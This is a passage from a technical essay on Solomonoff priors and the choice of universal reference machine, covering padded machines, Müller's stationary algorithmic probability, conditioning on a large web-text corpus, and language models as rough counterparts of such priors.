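Padding can distort more than one prediction if no single symbol refutes the favoured hypothesis. Suppose the machine copies its input, instead of printing ones, unless the first 100 bits are zeros. Its user begins almost certain that the sequence consists of fair coin flips. If the data are 0101..., the alternating hypothesis becomes more probable than the coin only after about 100 symbols, plus a few for the complexity of the pattern. Someone who uses U and has already seen a million real coin flips needs only about 30 symbols, plus a constant, because the flips are much weaker evidence that the sequence will stay random than that it has been random so far.

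### Can any finite text match the padded machine?

A text of 10^26 bits may be long enough to lower one string by 100 bits, but to match the padded machine it would have to lower every string that contains a 0 by about 100 bits. There seems to be no published answer to whether, for every universal prior, some finite text can match it on all strings at once. A program that Wood and colleagues use for another purpose can be used to prove that no finite text can match the padded machine's prior if N exceeds a certain constant.

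The program described earlier stops U once it has printed n symbols. For the proof, we assign each number a fixed string, called its label, so that every label contains a 0 and no label is the beginning of another. We then change the program so that it prints the label of n after the n symbols instead of stopping there.

Let b be any text, and let n be its length. The modified program needs K(n) bits to specify n and a bits for its other instructions. It can print b in every way that U can, and it then always prints the label. Hence

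M_U(label|b) ≥ 2^(-a) × 2^(-K(n)).

Without b, U gives the label a probability of at most 2^d × 2^(-K(n)), for some constant d. This follows from a standard result that Hutter uses: if a program can approximate the probabilities of a list of objects from below, and they sum to at most 1, then none of them exceeds 2^(-K) by more than a constant factor. The labels meet both conditions, because no label is the beginning of another. The padded machine lowers the label by N bits, so

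M_pad(label) ≤ 2^(d-N) × 2^(-K(n)).

Dividing the first bound by this one shows that U's probability for the label after b is at least 2^(N-a-d) times the padded machine's. The constants a and d depend on U and on how labels are written, but not on b or N. So if N is greater than a + d + 1, the two priors differ by more than a factor of 2 on some string, whatever b is. The same argument works for any larger factor if N is large enough.

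A longer text doesn't help, because a program can use the text's length as information. A program that encodes n can find where b ends and also print the label of n with almost no extra bits. Under U's conditional prior, the K(n) bits are counted only once for both. The padded machine requires K(n) bits for the label plus another N bits.

Rescaling brought the previous section's machine close to U's conditional prior, but it can't remove this mismatch. For rescaling to work, U's probabilities for the label and for a run of ones would have to be the same large multiple of the padded machine's. But the padded machine already gives every run of ones a probability close to 1, so that multiple would exceed 1.

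Conditioning therefore cannot reproduce every change of machine, either exactly or to within any factor fixed in advance. For a given U, some universal priors encode a degree of doubt that no record of observations could produce, so hidden evidence cannot justify the choice of such a machine. The padded machine is contrived, though, and conditioning U on a short run of ones approximates it to within an ordinary tolerance. The remaining differences concern events to which both assign very low probability, and they become important only if one of those events occurs.

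The table compares the methods, each starting from U's prior. The limits for side tapes and earlier data are on the probability of any continuation and omit additive constants.

| Method | How far it can raise a probability | How far it can lower a probability | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the machine to V | To any level below 1 | To any level above 0 | A code word for V, of c bits |
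| Fixing the start of the program | To 1 | To 0 | An event of probability 2^(-c), which nobody observes |
| Text b on a side tape | By K(b) bits | By a constant | About as many bits as it takes to describe what it should favour |
| Earlier data b, of n bits | By K(b) bits, plus a term that grows like log n | By K(n) bits | About 2^N/N^2 bits of text to lower a string by N bits |
| Earlier data with an end marker | By K(b) bits, plus a term that grows like log n | By a constant | No length of text is enough for larger reductions |

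## Is there a neutral machine to start from?

Every comparison so far has taken some machine U as given. If a machine can encode background knowledge, someone who wants to start with none needs a machine that encodes none. Rathmanner and Hutter, in a passage from their treatise quoted on the website Quotables (2018), compare a biased machine to a computer with an arbitrary long number wired into its hardware. They assume that the reference machine is "natural", meaning free of such bias. They admit that "natural" has no rigorous definition, but think an intuitive one is possible.

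### A random walk among machines

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* tries to define precisely what makes a universal machine "natural". It compares two machines on a string s of a million coin flips. U_nice, a simple machine, gives s a probability of about 2^(-1,000,000). U_bad prints s if its first input bit is 0 and otherwise runs U_nice on the rest of the input, so it gives s a probability of more than 1/2. Both machines are universal, and the standard theory does not rank one above the other.

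As with the machine that had an image built in, imitation is much easier in one direction. U_bad needs one bit to imitate U_nice, but U_nice needs about a million to imitate U_bad. Müller's idea is that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate.

To turn this idea into a weight for each machine, Müller considers a universal machine that reads one random bit. Fixing that bit gives a new machine, as in program-prefix conditioning. For example, U_bad becomes U_nice after reading a 1. At least one of the two bits always leaves the machine universal. If both do, a coin flip picks the bit, and if only one does, the machine reads that one. Repeating this step gives a random walk among universal machines.

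Suppose there were only two machines, and the walk moved from the good one to the bad one with probability one in a million, and back with probability 1/2. In the long run, moves in the two directions balance, so the walk would spend about two millionths of its time at the bad machine. These long-run shares of time form a **stationary distribution**, meaning that another step leaves them unchanged. If the walk through all universal machines had a stationary distribution, it would give each machine a weight that nobody had chosen, and averaging the machines' priors with these weights would give a neutral prior.

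Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists. The proof uses a machine M_1 that divides its input into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more bits. If a block contains only zeros, M_1 runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of the input. Otherwise it goes on to the next block. Let M_2 be the machine that remains after the first block if that block was not zero, M_3 the one that remains after the second, and so on. All of these machines are universal, because a block of zeros always leads to the ordinary machine. But the i-th block contains only zeros with probability 2^(-i), so the probability that this never happens is

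1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × ... ≈ 0.29.

A walk that starts at M_1 therefore has at least a 29 per cent chance of never returning. Since the walk can also get from any universal machine to any other, the long-run probability of finding it at any particular machine is zero. Müller compares M_1 to a computer virus, because it mostly turns into slightly modified copies of itself.

Stationary shares do exist for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, the designer picks a short string u and a universal machine U, then modifies every machine so that it resets to U whenever u appears in the input. If u has two bits, the modified U has a share of at least 1/4. These shares depend on the designer's choice of U, so they are no more neutral than that choice.

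Even where stationary shares exist, Müller's general bounds don't guarantee that natural machines get larger shares than unnatural ones. If U_nice and U_bad are both in the set, the bounds imply only that U_nice's share is at least half of U_bad's and at most about 2^(1,000,000) times as large.

### The renaming argument

Müller's second proof also suggests why other approaches fail. It starts with any computable rule that renames output strings one-to-one, such as exchanging 0s and 1s, and applies it to the output of every machine. If machine C becomes machine D after reading a certain bit, then the renamed C becomes the renamed D after the same bit. Renaming therefore leaves the structure of the walk unchanged, so a machine and its renamed version must have equal shares. Each universal machine has infinitely many renamed versions, and since the shares cannot add up to more than 1, these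 equal shares must all be zero.

Renaming also works for machines that print endless sequences. For example, flipping every symbol from the eleventh onwards exchanges "zeros forever" with "ten zeros, then ones" and leaves the fair coin unchanged. In the earlier example, machine A favoured "zeros forever" and machine B favoured "ten zeros, then ones". Applying this flip to A produces B's weights. A method based only on how machines simulate one another therefore cannot rank A above B, although most people would call only A natural.

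Müller gives renaming a physical interpretation. To measure the complexity of a gas's state, we have to write the positions and velocities of its particles as a string. The string could list either the positions or the velocities first, and could use various number formats. Switching between two such encodings renames the states and can change their complexity. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the compiler constants will face this ambiguity, and concludes that all such attempts must fail.

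This is a proof for methods that treat renamed machines alike, but a method could treat some renamings as more legitimate than others. Exchanging 0s and 1s takes a few instructions, while exchanging the string 0 with Müller's string s takes about a million bits. A commenter on *stationary algorithmic probability*, an online follow-up to Müller's paper, similarly objects that we shouldn't expect the world to look the same from a needlessly complicated machine. The commenter suggests weighting the renamings and defining the weights together with the walk's probabilities, but doesn't have a way to derive them. Simplicity would be the obvious basis for the weights, but the walk was supposed to provide the neutral measure of simplicity this requires. Some troublesome renamings are also very simple, including the one that turns A into B.

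The post came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It points out that Müller's walk penalises machines that are hard to imitate, but not machines that are bad at imitating others. The proof based on M_1 no longer works if the walk's probabilities are changed to correct this. However, the post reports that a draft by two people it calls Jacob and Janos extends the negative result to other rules for choosing the next machine.

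Two further ideas appear in the comments on *stationary algorithmic probability*. The first is to give machines scores instead of probabilities, so the total can be infinite and only the ratios matter. A machine scores well if it and many other machines can imitate each other with few bits. But the commenter who constructed this score found that a machine can come close to the maximum just by imitating variations of itself well. The second idea is to rank only machines without output, since renaming cannot affect them. The same commenter considers it unresolved whether this could work.

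### Other ways to choose a machine

Choosing the smallest universal machine doesn't identify a single neutral one, because different machines can be the same size. If we exchange 0 and 1 in a machine's printing instructions, we get another machine of the same size, whose prior gives each string the probability that the first machine gave to the same string with its 0s and 1s swapped. Size also depends on what we count, because a designer can often reduce the number of internal states by using more tape symbols. And although a small machine has no room for a million-bit image, it can still contain a strong bias that has a short description. The padded machine, for example, needs only a few extra instructions to make a 0 extremely improbable.

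A related approach counts the size of the machine as well as the length of the program. Barmpalias and Dowe explain that Kolmogorov's definition of complexity amounts to minimising the sum of the two. U_bad then has no advantage on s, because its one-bit program comes with a million-bit machine. They add that the exact definition of a machine's size is not essential, because another definition changes the result only slightly. That is a good answer for long strings, but with little data a small difference in the constant can decide which hypothesis ranks first.

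Hutter would count a machine as natural only if short compilers exist between it and an agreed reference machine. This requirement keeps the invariance theorem's bounds small, and it excludes U_bad if the reference machine is ordinary. But if people had agreed on U_bad as the reference, the requirement would exclude U_nice, which needs a million bits to imitate U_bad. The requirement also does little to protect agents, because Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can meet it.

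Averaging the priors of many machines, instead of picking one, requires choosing weights, and an infinite list of machines cannot have equal positive weights that add up to 1. If a program can list the machines and approximate their weights from below, the average is the prior of a single universal machine, by Wood and colleagues' theorem, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine. A program cannot list all the universal machines without also listing machines that are not universal, which follows from a classification that Barmpalias and Dowe give for prefix-free machines. Including those other machines does not remove the need to choose, because a Solomonoff prior is already a weighted average over all machines.

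One could also let machines choose. Start with any machine, find the machine with the shortest code word on it, move to that one, and repeat until some machine ranks itself first. Müller uses a construction, for a different purpose, that shows why this fails. Let B be any universal machine, and define W as follows:

- If the first input bit is 0, W starts again on the rest of the input.
- If the first input bit is 1, W runs B on the rest.

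W has a one-bit code word for itself, so it ranks itself joint first with B. The zeros at the start of the input only delay B, so W has exactly the same prior as B. So every universal prior, including the padded machine's, belongs to some machine that ranks itself first.

In practice, many people would take a universal machine from a textbook. The textbook's author designed the machine before seeing the data, usually to make proofs easy, so it is very unlikely to contain a million-bit image that happens to match the data. Biases of a few bits are harder to rule out. The author also chose operations such as copying and counting because people had found them useful, so even a textbook machine reflects a little human experience.

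### The machine as a record of experience

Solomonoff's view of the choice of machine changed. *MAIN Points of Algorithmic Probability* (Solomonoff, 1985) described the probabilities as relatively insensitive to that choice, especially with a lot of data. In 2009, he emphasised that the choice can change results considerably when there is little data, as is common in AI. By then he wanted the machine to carry prior information because, as he wrote, we can make predictions without data but not without prior information. People who value objectivity can agree on a default machine, but they give up some accuracy.

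He illustrated this with a scientist who is born with just enough prior information to learn to walk and communicate. Each problem the scientist solves adds methods for solving later ones, so the prior develops over the scientist's life.

Someone who uses a single objective machine for all problems can still put their prior knowledge on a side tape, which has exactly the same effect as building it into the machine. Solomonoff therefore went too far in claiming that such a machine would leave no way to use prior information. His argument is stronger for knowledge that nobody can write down, or for degrees of doubt that no text can produce. Changes to a programming language can express all universal mixtures but no other priors, although he wrote that they can express any conceivable prior.

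His view leaves open how to justify the first prior. Experience can justify the scientist's adult prior, but only given the prior the scientist was born with. If we explain that inborn prior by evolution, we still need an earlier prior to judge what the evolutionary record supports.

Chris Wallace connected learning and machines in a similar way. His method of inference, minimum message length, chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Dowe (2010) explains that one can also think of this as finding the shortest input that makes a universal machine print the data. In the definition of universality probability, the information a person has gathered corresponds to the bits a machine has already read. Those bits determine how the machine treats all later input, so learning amounts to switching to a different machine.

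Wallace's conjecture that learners eventually lose universality was wrong, but a machine can lose universality if someone builds a lesson into it and leaves no code word for the possibility that the lesson is false. Reserving a short code word for an ordinary universal machine prevents this, as it did for the rule that every second symbol is a 1.

### A human brain as the reference machine

If the machine is a record of experience, an adult brain might seem an excellent choice. In 2018, Oliver Habryka, who works on the online forum LessWrong, asked whether a brain would be a valid choice. He imagined a simulated person in an empty room with an infinitely large notebook as the tape. The input is instructions in English, and the person outputs an encoding of sensory data, such as a video.

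The researcher Jessica Taylor replied that this would be a universal machine if the brain is computable and the person can follow an instruction such as "run this program on the rest of the message". The person would also have to live long enough and make no mistakes. A Python program would then need only slightly more input than on a Python interpreter, because the message must include the instruction to run it. Imitating the brain on a Python interpreter would take much more input, because the Python program would have to contain a description of the brain. By Müller's standard, the brain is therefore more like U_bad than U_nice.

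Habryka was worried about explanations such as "the woman at the end of the street is a witch, she did it". On an ordinary machine, this hypothesis needs a long program that describes people, streets and magic. A person already understands these words, so the sentence is enough to convey the hypothesis.

Taylor answered that a short hypothesis still has to predict the data. The witch hypothesis might do relatively well on strange, rare events, but it doesn't predict what a video of an ordinary building will show. Suppose that "a witch did it" takes 112 bits, at 8 bits per character, and gives a recording a probability of 2^(-1000). A causal explanation that takes 600 bits and gives the recording a probability of 2^(-100) totals 700 bits, compared with 1,112 for the witch hypothesis. The causal explanation is then 2^412 times as probable. With only a few bits of data, the witch hypothesis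 would keep most of its 488-bit prior advantage.

Taylor also objected that the reference machine is supposed to supply a prior, while a brain is more like a posterior, the probabilities someone has after learning from data. A prior taken from a brain can overfit what the person already knows. Taylor thought this would matter particularly for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its whole plan using its original prior, which it never revises. An agent that started with a brain's knowledge would not care about possibilities which that knowledge rules out, even if its plan was supposed to account for them.

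### Counting the same evidence twice

Consider a coin that comes up heads with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and suppose that both hypotheses start with equal weight. Ten flips give seven heads and three tails. The first hypothesis is now favoured by a factor of

(3/4)^7 × (1/4)^3 / ((1/4)^7 × (3/4)^3) = 3^4 = 81,

so its probability is 81/82, or about 0.988. A designer can build this result into a machine by giving the two hypotheses weights in the ratio 81 to 1. If the machine's user then conditions on the same ten flips, the ratio becomes 81 × 81 = 6,561 to 1, and the probability rises to about 0.9998.

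The user has become much more confident without seeing any new flips. If someone repeatedly picks one of the two coins at random and flips it ten times, the second coin will produce one in 82 of the runs with seven heads. The user expects it to produce only one in 6,562. Correcting the mistake also takes more data. Someone who counted the original flips once returns to even odds when later flips contain four more tails than heads, while someone who counted them twice needs eight more.

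Suppose we use a full Solomonoff prior, b is a million coin flips, and V is the machine from earlier that runs U and removes an initial b. If the user then enters b as new data, it counts as a second copy. The hypothesis that the first million symbols repeat may take only a few dozen bits to describe and predicts the second copy perfectly, so V's user will soon be nearly certain of the repetition and may well expect a third copy.

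If b is on a side tape instead, conditioning on b as earlier data has almost no effect. It changes the probability of any continuation by at most a constant factor, because a short program can copy b from the tape and then start afresh. A hypothesis about what comes next therefore loses at most a constant number of bits, however badly it would have predicted b. The user doesn't become overconfident, but can no longer use the data in b to test hypotheses.

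A brain can cause both problems, because it stores memories as well as general beliefs formed from experience. Habryka's simulated person is supposed to reproduce past sensory data. If the person remembers these data exactly, the one-sentence instruction "write down what you remember, then continue as if a witch had taken over" fits all of them, so they provide no evidence against the witch.

These problems disappear if the user records which observations went into the machine and conditions only on later ones. A good posterior from past data is a good prior for predicting tomorrow's data. With a brain, it is hard to separate the earlier observations from the later ones, because a person may remember a conclusion long after forgetting the observations behind it. A machine that already incorporates the experiments in a physics textbook also cannot be used to measure how well they support the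 theory they were used to teach, because those experiments are the reason the theory has a short description on that machine.

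## What would a prior built from internet text favour and rule out?

A large collection of web pages is an explicit background string b, whereas nobody can list everything a human brain knows. Suppose that b has about 10^14 bits, which is 12.5 terabytes, or 12.5 trillion 8-bit characters. This round number is illustrative, and its exact value matters little because most of the results depend on the logarithm of the text's length. Hutter's bound on K(n) gives about 58 bits for a text of this length, 43 bits for one gigabyte, and 68 bits for a text a thousand times as long as b. These figures omit additive constants, as do later figures in bits unless stated otherwise.

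The resulting prior depends on whether the machine receives b on a side tape, which programs can use as a library, or as earlier data, which serves as evidence.

### The text as a library

Suppose that a scientific theory takes 100,000 bits to describe, or about 2,000 words, and that the description appears somewhere in b. Without b, the theory has a weight of about 2^(-100,000). With b on a side tape, a program can copy the description instead of containing it. The program must specify where the passage starts, which takes 47 bits as an ordinary binary number and about 58 in self-delimiting form. It must also specify the passage's length, which takes about 25 bits. The theory now takes about 83 bits, plus the instructions for copying the passage and using it.

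This reduces how much data the theory needs to overtake a shorter rule of thumb. Suppose the rule takes 1,000 bits, does not appear in b, and loses 0.1 bits more per observation than the theory. Without b, the theory overtakes the rule after 990,000 observations. The theory is ahead from the start with b, as long as the extra instructions take fewer than about 900 bits.

Those instructions could be much longer than that. If the passage is a computer program, they include an interpreter for its programming language, and if it is in English, they have to turn English sentences into probabilities for the new data. A hand-written program that did the latter might take millions of bits, in which case the side tape wouldn't help with a single theory of 100,000 bits. The saving depends on whether a short program can learn English from the other 12.5 trillion characters on the tape. In principle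 one can, because a side-tape program can treat b as data and learn whatever prefix conditioning would learn from it, using at most about 58 extra bits.

A false theory of the same length also takes 83 bits to specify, and so does a fantasy novel's system of magic. A refutation printed directly below a theory doesn't lengthen the program that specifies the theory, because the program can copy the theory and skip the refutation. The refutation's only possible effect is to shorten the programs for rival theories.

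Repetition does increase a theory's weight. If a million pages contain the same theory, a million different programs can copy it, and their contributions add up. This multiplies the theory's weight by a million, or about 20 bits, to about 2^-63. A rumour that a million people have copied therefore starts with a million times the weight of a discovery that one person has reported. If each new observation favours the discovery by one bit, 20 observations will cancel the rumour's advantage.

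The side tape also weakens a protection against theories fitted to known results. Hutter discusses this protection in connection with the problem of old evidence, which is whether data can support a theory proposed after the data were known. His example is Mercury's orbit, whose anomaly astronomers knew about long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. Hutter answers that a theory H built around evidence E must contain the information in E, so K(H) is at least about K(E) and the prior automatically penalises H.

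If E is on the side tape, the penalty mostly disappears. A program can copy either general relativity or a table of Mercury's recorded positions from b, so a "theory" that consists of the table needs a program about as short as general relativity does. New observations will soon count against the table because it doesn't predict new positions, but the recorded positions no longer can.

### The text as evidence

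When b is earlier data, everything in b that a hypothesis fails to predict lowers that hypothesis's weight. According to *Universal Learning Theory*, the total logarithmic loss of M_U on a string is at most the length of any program that prints the string. If someone can compress b to 20 trillion bits, including the decompression program, M_U's loss on b is at most 20 trillion bits. This bound holds even if no computable process generated the web.

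Suppose one hypothesis about b has a world model with a billion bits of geography, physics and history that a second hypothesis lacks. This knowledge helps predict which place name or measurement comes next, and saves a thousandth of a bit per character on average, or 12.5 billion bits over 12.5 trillion characters. Subtracting the billion bits for the larger model leaves a net saving of 11.5 billion bits, so the first hypothesis is 2 to the power of 11.5 billion times as probable as the second.

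Compression contests rank programs in a similar way. The introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter* describes the Hutter Prize, a 50,000-euro prize that Hutter launched in 2006 based on the idea that good compression is closely related to intelligence. Contestants try to compress the first 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of Wikipedia better than their predecessors. Prefix conditioning ranks hypotheses by the size of the decompression program plus the size of the compressed file. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so b is 12,500 times as long as the larger Wikipedia file.

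Fictions no longer have the same prior probability as well-supported theories. The hypothesis that the Earth is flat, and that people wrote the web pages on this flat Earth, has to account for flight times, time zones, satellite photographs and millions of travel reports. If a round Earth predicts these even slightly better, the flat-Earth hypothesis may incur a relative penalty of millions or billions of bits.

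But the hypothesis "a round Earth produced this text, and the new data come from a flat one" predicts b just as well as the best round-Earth hypothesis. It only needs extra bits to specify where the text ends and to describe the flat Earth. By the restart bound, any continuation of b loses at most about 58 bits compared with side-tape conditioning.

| Hypothesis | Cost with b on a side tape | Cost with b as earlier data |
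|---|---|---|
| The new data follow a true theory described in b | 83 bits | At most 141 bits |
| The new data follow a fictional theory described in b | 83 bits | At most 141 bits |
| The fictional theory also holds for the world in which people wrote b | 83 bits, since b is not evidence | Possibly billions of bits more than the best hypothesis |
| The new data follow a 100,000-bit theory that b does not help to describe | 100,000 bits | At most 100,058 bits |

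The web text therefore rules out no prediction about what comes next. It can make some accounts of the past untenable, but other hypotheses fit the past and then make the same predictions as those accounts.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter recommend choosing between the two methods by the type of knowledge. Earlier observations, perhaps from similar experiments, should go in front of the sequence. A partial hypothesis that someone knows or strongly suspects to be correct should go on the extra input. They also call the methods "theoretically nearly equivalent". That is fair for predictions, where the two methods differ by at most about 58 bits in either direction, but wrong for the weights of hypotheses about where the text came from, which can differ by billions of bits. Web text doesn't fit either category, because the same page can contain a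 table of measurements and an unfounded theory about them.

### What follows the last web page

Someone who has conditioned on b expects more web pages by default. Most of the weight is on programs that predicted b well, and these normally continue as before. A program that produces web text for exactly n symbols and then something else generally has to contain the number n, which makes it longer and lowers its weight. Because b includes many abrupt changes, such as from a recipe to a court judgment, they also expect changes of that kind at about the usual rate.

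The penalty for a completely new kind of change is close to what ordinary statistics would give. Laplace's rule of succession assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an event that has not occurred in n trials. For a text of 10^14 bits, this is a penalty of about 47 bits, compared with 58 from the bound on K(n).

Hutter proves a more precise result for computable sequences. Let x be the first n symbols of such a sequence, and let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Up to constant factors, the probability that the sequence departs from its rule at symbol n is at least 2^(-K(n)) and at most 2^(2Km(x) − K(n)). For a run of ones, Km(x) is a small constant and the two bounds agree. For a web corpus, Km(x) may be trillions of bits, so the upper bound is far greater than 1 and does not limit the probability. The prior may therefore assign a change a probability much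 higher than 2^(-58) if something in the text points to it. For instance, the person who assembles the corpus could add a last page that announces a camera feed. Many headings on the web correctly describe what follows them, so hypotheses that treat such announcements as accurate will have gained weight.

Without an announcement, we can estimate what it costs to switch from web text to a camera feed. Suppose that the leading hypothesis contains a model of the physical world, including the people who wrote the pages. To predict the feed, a program must then add:

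- the point where the text ends, at up to 58 bits
- the video format, which it can copy from a technical page in b for about 83 bits
- the camera's location to within a square metre of the Earth's surface, at 49 bits
- the second at which the recording starts, within a period of 50 years, at 31 bits
- the direction in which the camera points, to within about a degree, at 16 bits

The total is about 237 bits. If hypotheses that expect more web text lose half a bit more per bit of the feed than the camera hypothesis does, the camera hypothesis overtakes them after about 474 bits. That is less than a ten-thousandth of one uncompressed 512 by 512 pixel image, like those in Chernov and colleagues' example.

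The world model itself isn't in the list. It may take a billion bits to describe, but it has already gained weight by predicting the text, and the camera hypothesis reuses it. The feed will still contain details that no web page mentions, such as the positions of the leaves on a tree, and the predictor has to learn these from the images.

Conditioning on b also lowers the bound on the predictor's future errors. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of an agent that learns chess from scratch and at first makes mostly invalid moves. Suppose instead that we want to predict the moves in records of human games, and that a good account of how people play takes 100,000 bits. Without b, Hutter's bound on the expected sum of squared Hellinger distances is about 69,000. If b contains the account, the bound on the errors after b is (83 + 58) × ln 2, or about 98. Both figures leave out constants, including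 the extra bits needed to apply an account written in English, which are few only if the predictor has already learned to read from b.

### Proposals to start from the web

There seems to be no formal proposal for a prior that starts from a particular collection of web pages. The closest is Hutter's suggestion of placing a text y that contains all of our scientific knowledge before the new data x. In his 2007 paper, he claims that the predictions will then be good and less sensitive to the choice among "reasonable" machines. Rathmanner and Hutter repeat the suggestion in 2011. Neither work specifies a corpus or estimates how many bits of bias it would remove.

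In an online discussion of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, one participant suggested giving the agent the raw contents of the Internet Archive, a large library of saved web pages. On this view, nobody needs to tidy up the format, because the agent can learn any unfamiliar format with a fixed number of extra bits.

Another participant replied that the archive would at first be only a long string of characters to the agent. Even if it were assured that the contents were true, the agent would not know which of its observations the words referred to. "Light is a wave" is useful to a predictor only if it changes what the predictor expects to observe. The participant argued that connecting words to observations is almost as hard as starting with no knowledge, and that an archive wouldn't help a computable version of AIXI until somebody had done much of that work.

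For the ideal, uncomputable predictor, the first participant is right about the format. A single world model that explains both the text and the observations would also solve the second participant's problem. In the camera example, the model contains light, eyes and the people who write about them, so it links the word "blue" to a pixel value, and locating the camera takes about a hundred bits.

That solution depends on a world model compressing b better than a purely verbal one. A verbal model could predict that "blue" often follows "the sky is" without representing the sky. If such a model compressed b best, the predictor would have to learn about images almost from nothing. The world model compresses better if it saves more bits on the text than its longer description adds, and only measurements on real text can settle whether it does. The objection is more serious for computable approximations,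 because a program with limited time may find the verbal regularities long before it finds a model that connects them to anything else.

### Does a long text make the machine irrelevant?

Rathmanner and Hutter make a stronger claim than Hutter's earlier paper does. They write that if y contains all scientific knowledge, then yx is long for every x, so predictions will be "mostly unaffected" by the choice of machine. The argument depends on the length of the text, so we can test it on b.

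Suppose that U has a million-bit code word for V. The bound on the sum of squared Hellinger distances compares predictions with the true probabilities, but Hutter notes that the inequality behind it holds for any two semimeasures. It therefore also limits how far V's user should expect U's predictions to differ from V's. The expected sum over the whole text is at most 1,000,000 × ln 2, or about 693,000. A difference between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 adds about 0.01 to this sum, so V's user should expect at most about 70 million differences of that size among 10^14 predictions, or fewer than one in a million. Even with a code word of 2^30 bits, the expected fraction is below one in a thousand.

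Sterkenburg mentions this reading of convergence results, in which each predictor assigns probability 1 to a mixture containing it coming to agree with it. He does not rely on the reading, partly because it is harder to interpret for semimeasures.

The calculation also needs the code word to be short compared with the text. A commenter on *Frequentist Magic vs Bayesian Magic*, an online post in favour of universal priors, points out that the constants could be terrible, for example if the first Graham's number of guesses were bad. Graham's number is too large for anyone to write out its digits, and no collection of web pages would be long enough to overcome a constant of that size.

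When the code word is short enough, the text also removes biases about anything it contains evidence on. If V's designer gave the flat Earth a million-bit advantage, but the text favours a round Earth by a billion bits, the bias makes no practical difference. This part of the claim holds best, and it covers much of what people mean by scientific knowledge.

However, the fraction of one in a million is an average over all positions in the text, and someone who uses b as background knowledge cares mainly about the predictions just after b. *Universal Learning Theory* points out that the bounds limit the number of errors, but we generally cannot determine when they will occur. They are likely to occur at the end of b, because the data change there from web pages to whatever the user wants to predict.

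A designer can also put a disagreement at exactly this point. Let the hypothesis S generate the same probabilities as M_U for the first n symbols and then print ones forever. The designer forms the prior

M_V = 0.999 × S + 0.001 × M_U.

This mixture is universal, like Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, so it is the prior of some universal machine V. S and M_U give b the same probability, whatever b contains, so S still has 99.9 per cent of the weight after 10^14 bits of text. V's user is then almost certain that only ones will follow, whereas U's user may give a thousand ones in a row a probability of about 2^(-58).

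U's code word for V takes only about 58 bits plus a constant, because it contains just n and a few instructions, and V can imitate U with 10 extra bits. If the continuation is more complicated than "only ones", the code word grows by the length of the continuation's description. A longer text does not prevent the problem, because doubling n adds only about one bit to the code word. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for a short x one can always choose a machine that predicts any given continuation. The same is true of a long x if the designer may choose the machine after learning x's length.

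The designer does not have to know n, because S could copy M_U until the data first contain a symbol that never appears on web pages, and print ones from then on. The change also does not have to come at the end of the text. Suppose a hypothesis agrees with the physics textbooks until a certain day in the next hundred years, when the strength of gravity doubles. Specifying the day takes about 15 bits, and everything people have already written fits this hypothesis as well as it fits ordinary physics. A machine can favour it strongly, and no scientific text written before that day will count against it.

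The dominance bound does limit such disagreements when the code words are very short. If the code words that U and V have for each other add up to 20 bits, a continuation with a probability of 2^(-58) on U has a probability of at most 2^(-38) on V. But the code words between ordinary programming languages are likely to be much longer than 20 bits, so the bound no longer excludes a strong bias. Such a bias is unlikely because people rarely design machines with the end of a particular text in mind. The claim therefore depends on Hutter's restriction to "reasonable" machines, and is better understood as a judgement about the machines people choose than as a consequence of having a long text.

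For a pure predictor, the damage is also small. The first zero after b refutes S, and from then on V's user makes the same predictions as U's user, with a total loss 10 bits higher. But an agent that chooses its own actions may never see the evidence that would refute its equivalent of S.

Suppose the agent with the two levers and the dogmatic prior first reads the whole of b while following its policy. The text may include a million accurate reports of people who pulled the right lever and received 0.9. The environment that punishes this particular agent for departing from its policy predicts these reports exactly as well as the ordinary mixture does, so the agent keeps pulling the left lever.

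*Universal AI as Imitation* describes a related obstacle to learning how to act from language. A verbal description can specify behaviour that the learner has never encountered, but knowing what others did does not automatically enable the learner to do it. An agent chooses its own actions and treats what follows as evidence, whereas in a record of someone else's behaviour the actions are also observations. In the lever example, the agent can correctly predict what other people will receive for pulling the right lever and still expect to be punished if it pulls the lever itself.

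## What do language models show about priors learned from text?

A language model is a rough computable counterpart to a Solomonoff prior conditioned on the web, which nobody can compute. It is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, so that the tokens that actually come next in a large corpus get high probabilities. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer. After training, the model continues any text a user supplies, called the prompt.

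The untrained network and its training procedure play roughly the role of the reference machine U, because they determine which patterns the network learns easily. The corpus plays the role of the background string b, and the prompt is further data. The probability that a trained model assigns to a text x at the start of a document then corresponds to M_U(x|b).

### Do models favour simple sequences?

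In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) generated number sequences with simple languages that let them measure each sequence's complexity directly. The 2020 language model GPT-3 favoured the less complex sequences, and its larger and better variants favoured them more strongly. According to *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* by Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), Goldblum and colleagues found a bias towards low complexity even in networks with random parameters. Those networks had not learned from any text, so at least part of the preference comes from the architecture, which corresponds to the choice of universal machine in the analogy.

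*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar test on networks that forecast numerical series. Each trial compares a simple future with a version that has extra structure, and the number of extra bits needed to describe that version varies across trials. The models favour each future about half the time when the two are equally complex, and all of them nearly always favour the simple one when the difference is large. The models differ most from one another when the difference is moderate. The result for large differences is weak evidence of a general preference for simplicity, because the extra structure has no precedent in the past data, so a forecaster that only repeated old patterns would also reject it.

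Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, compared 26 language models of 0.8 to 35 billion parameters with a mixture of 177,591 programs, which is small enough to compute. Each program prints an endless sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a block of up to five digits, and others compute each digit from the previous one or two. A program of k bits has a weight proportional to 2^(-k). "Print 1 forever" takes 3.58 bits and has a weight of about 0.1, while each rule that uses two previous digits takes 20.43 bits and has a weight below one in a million.

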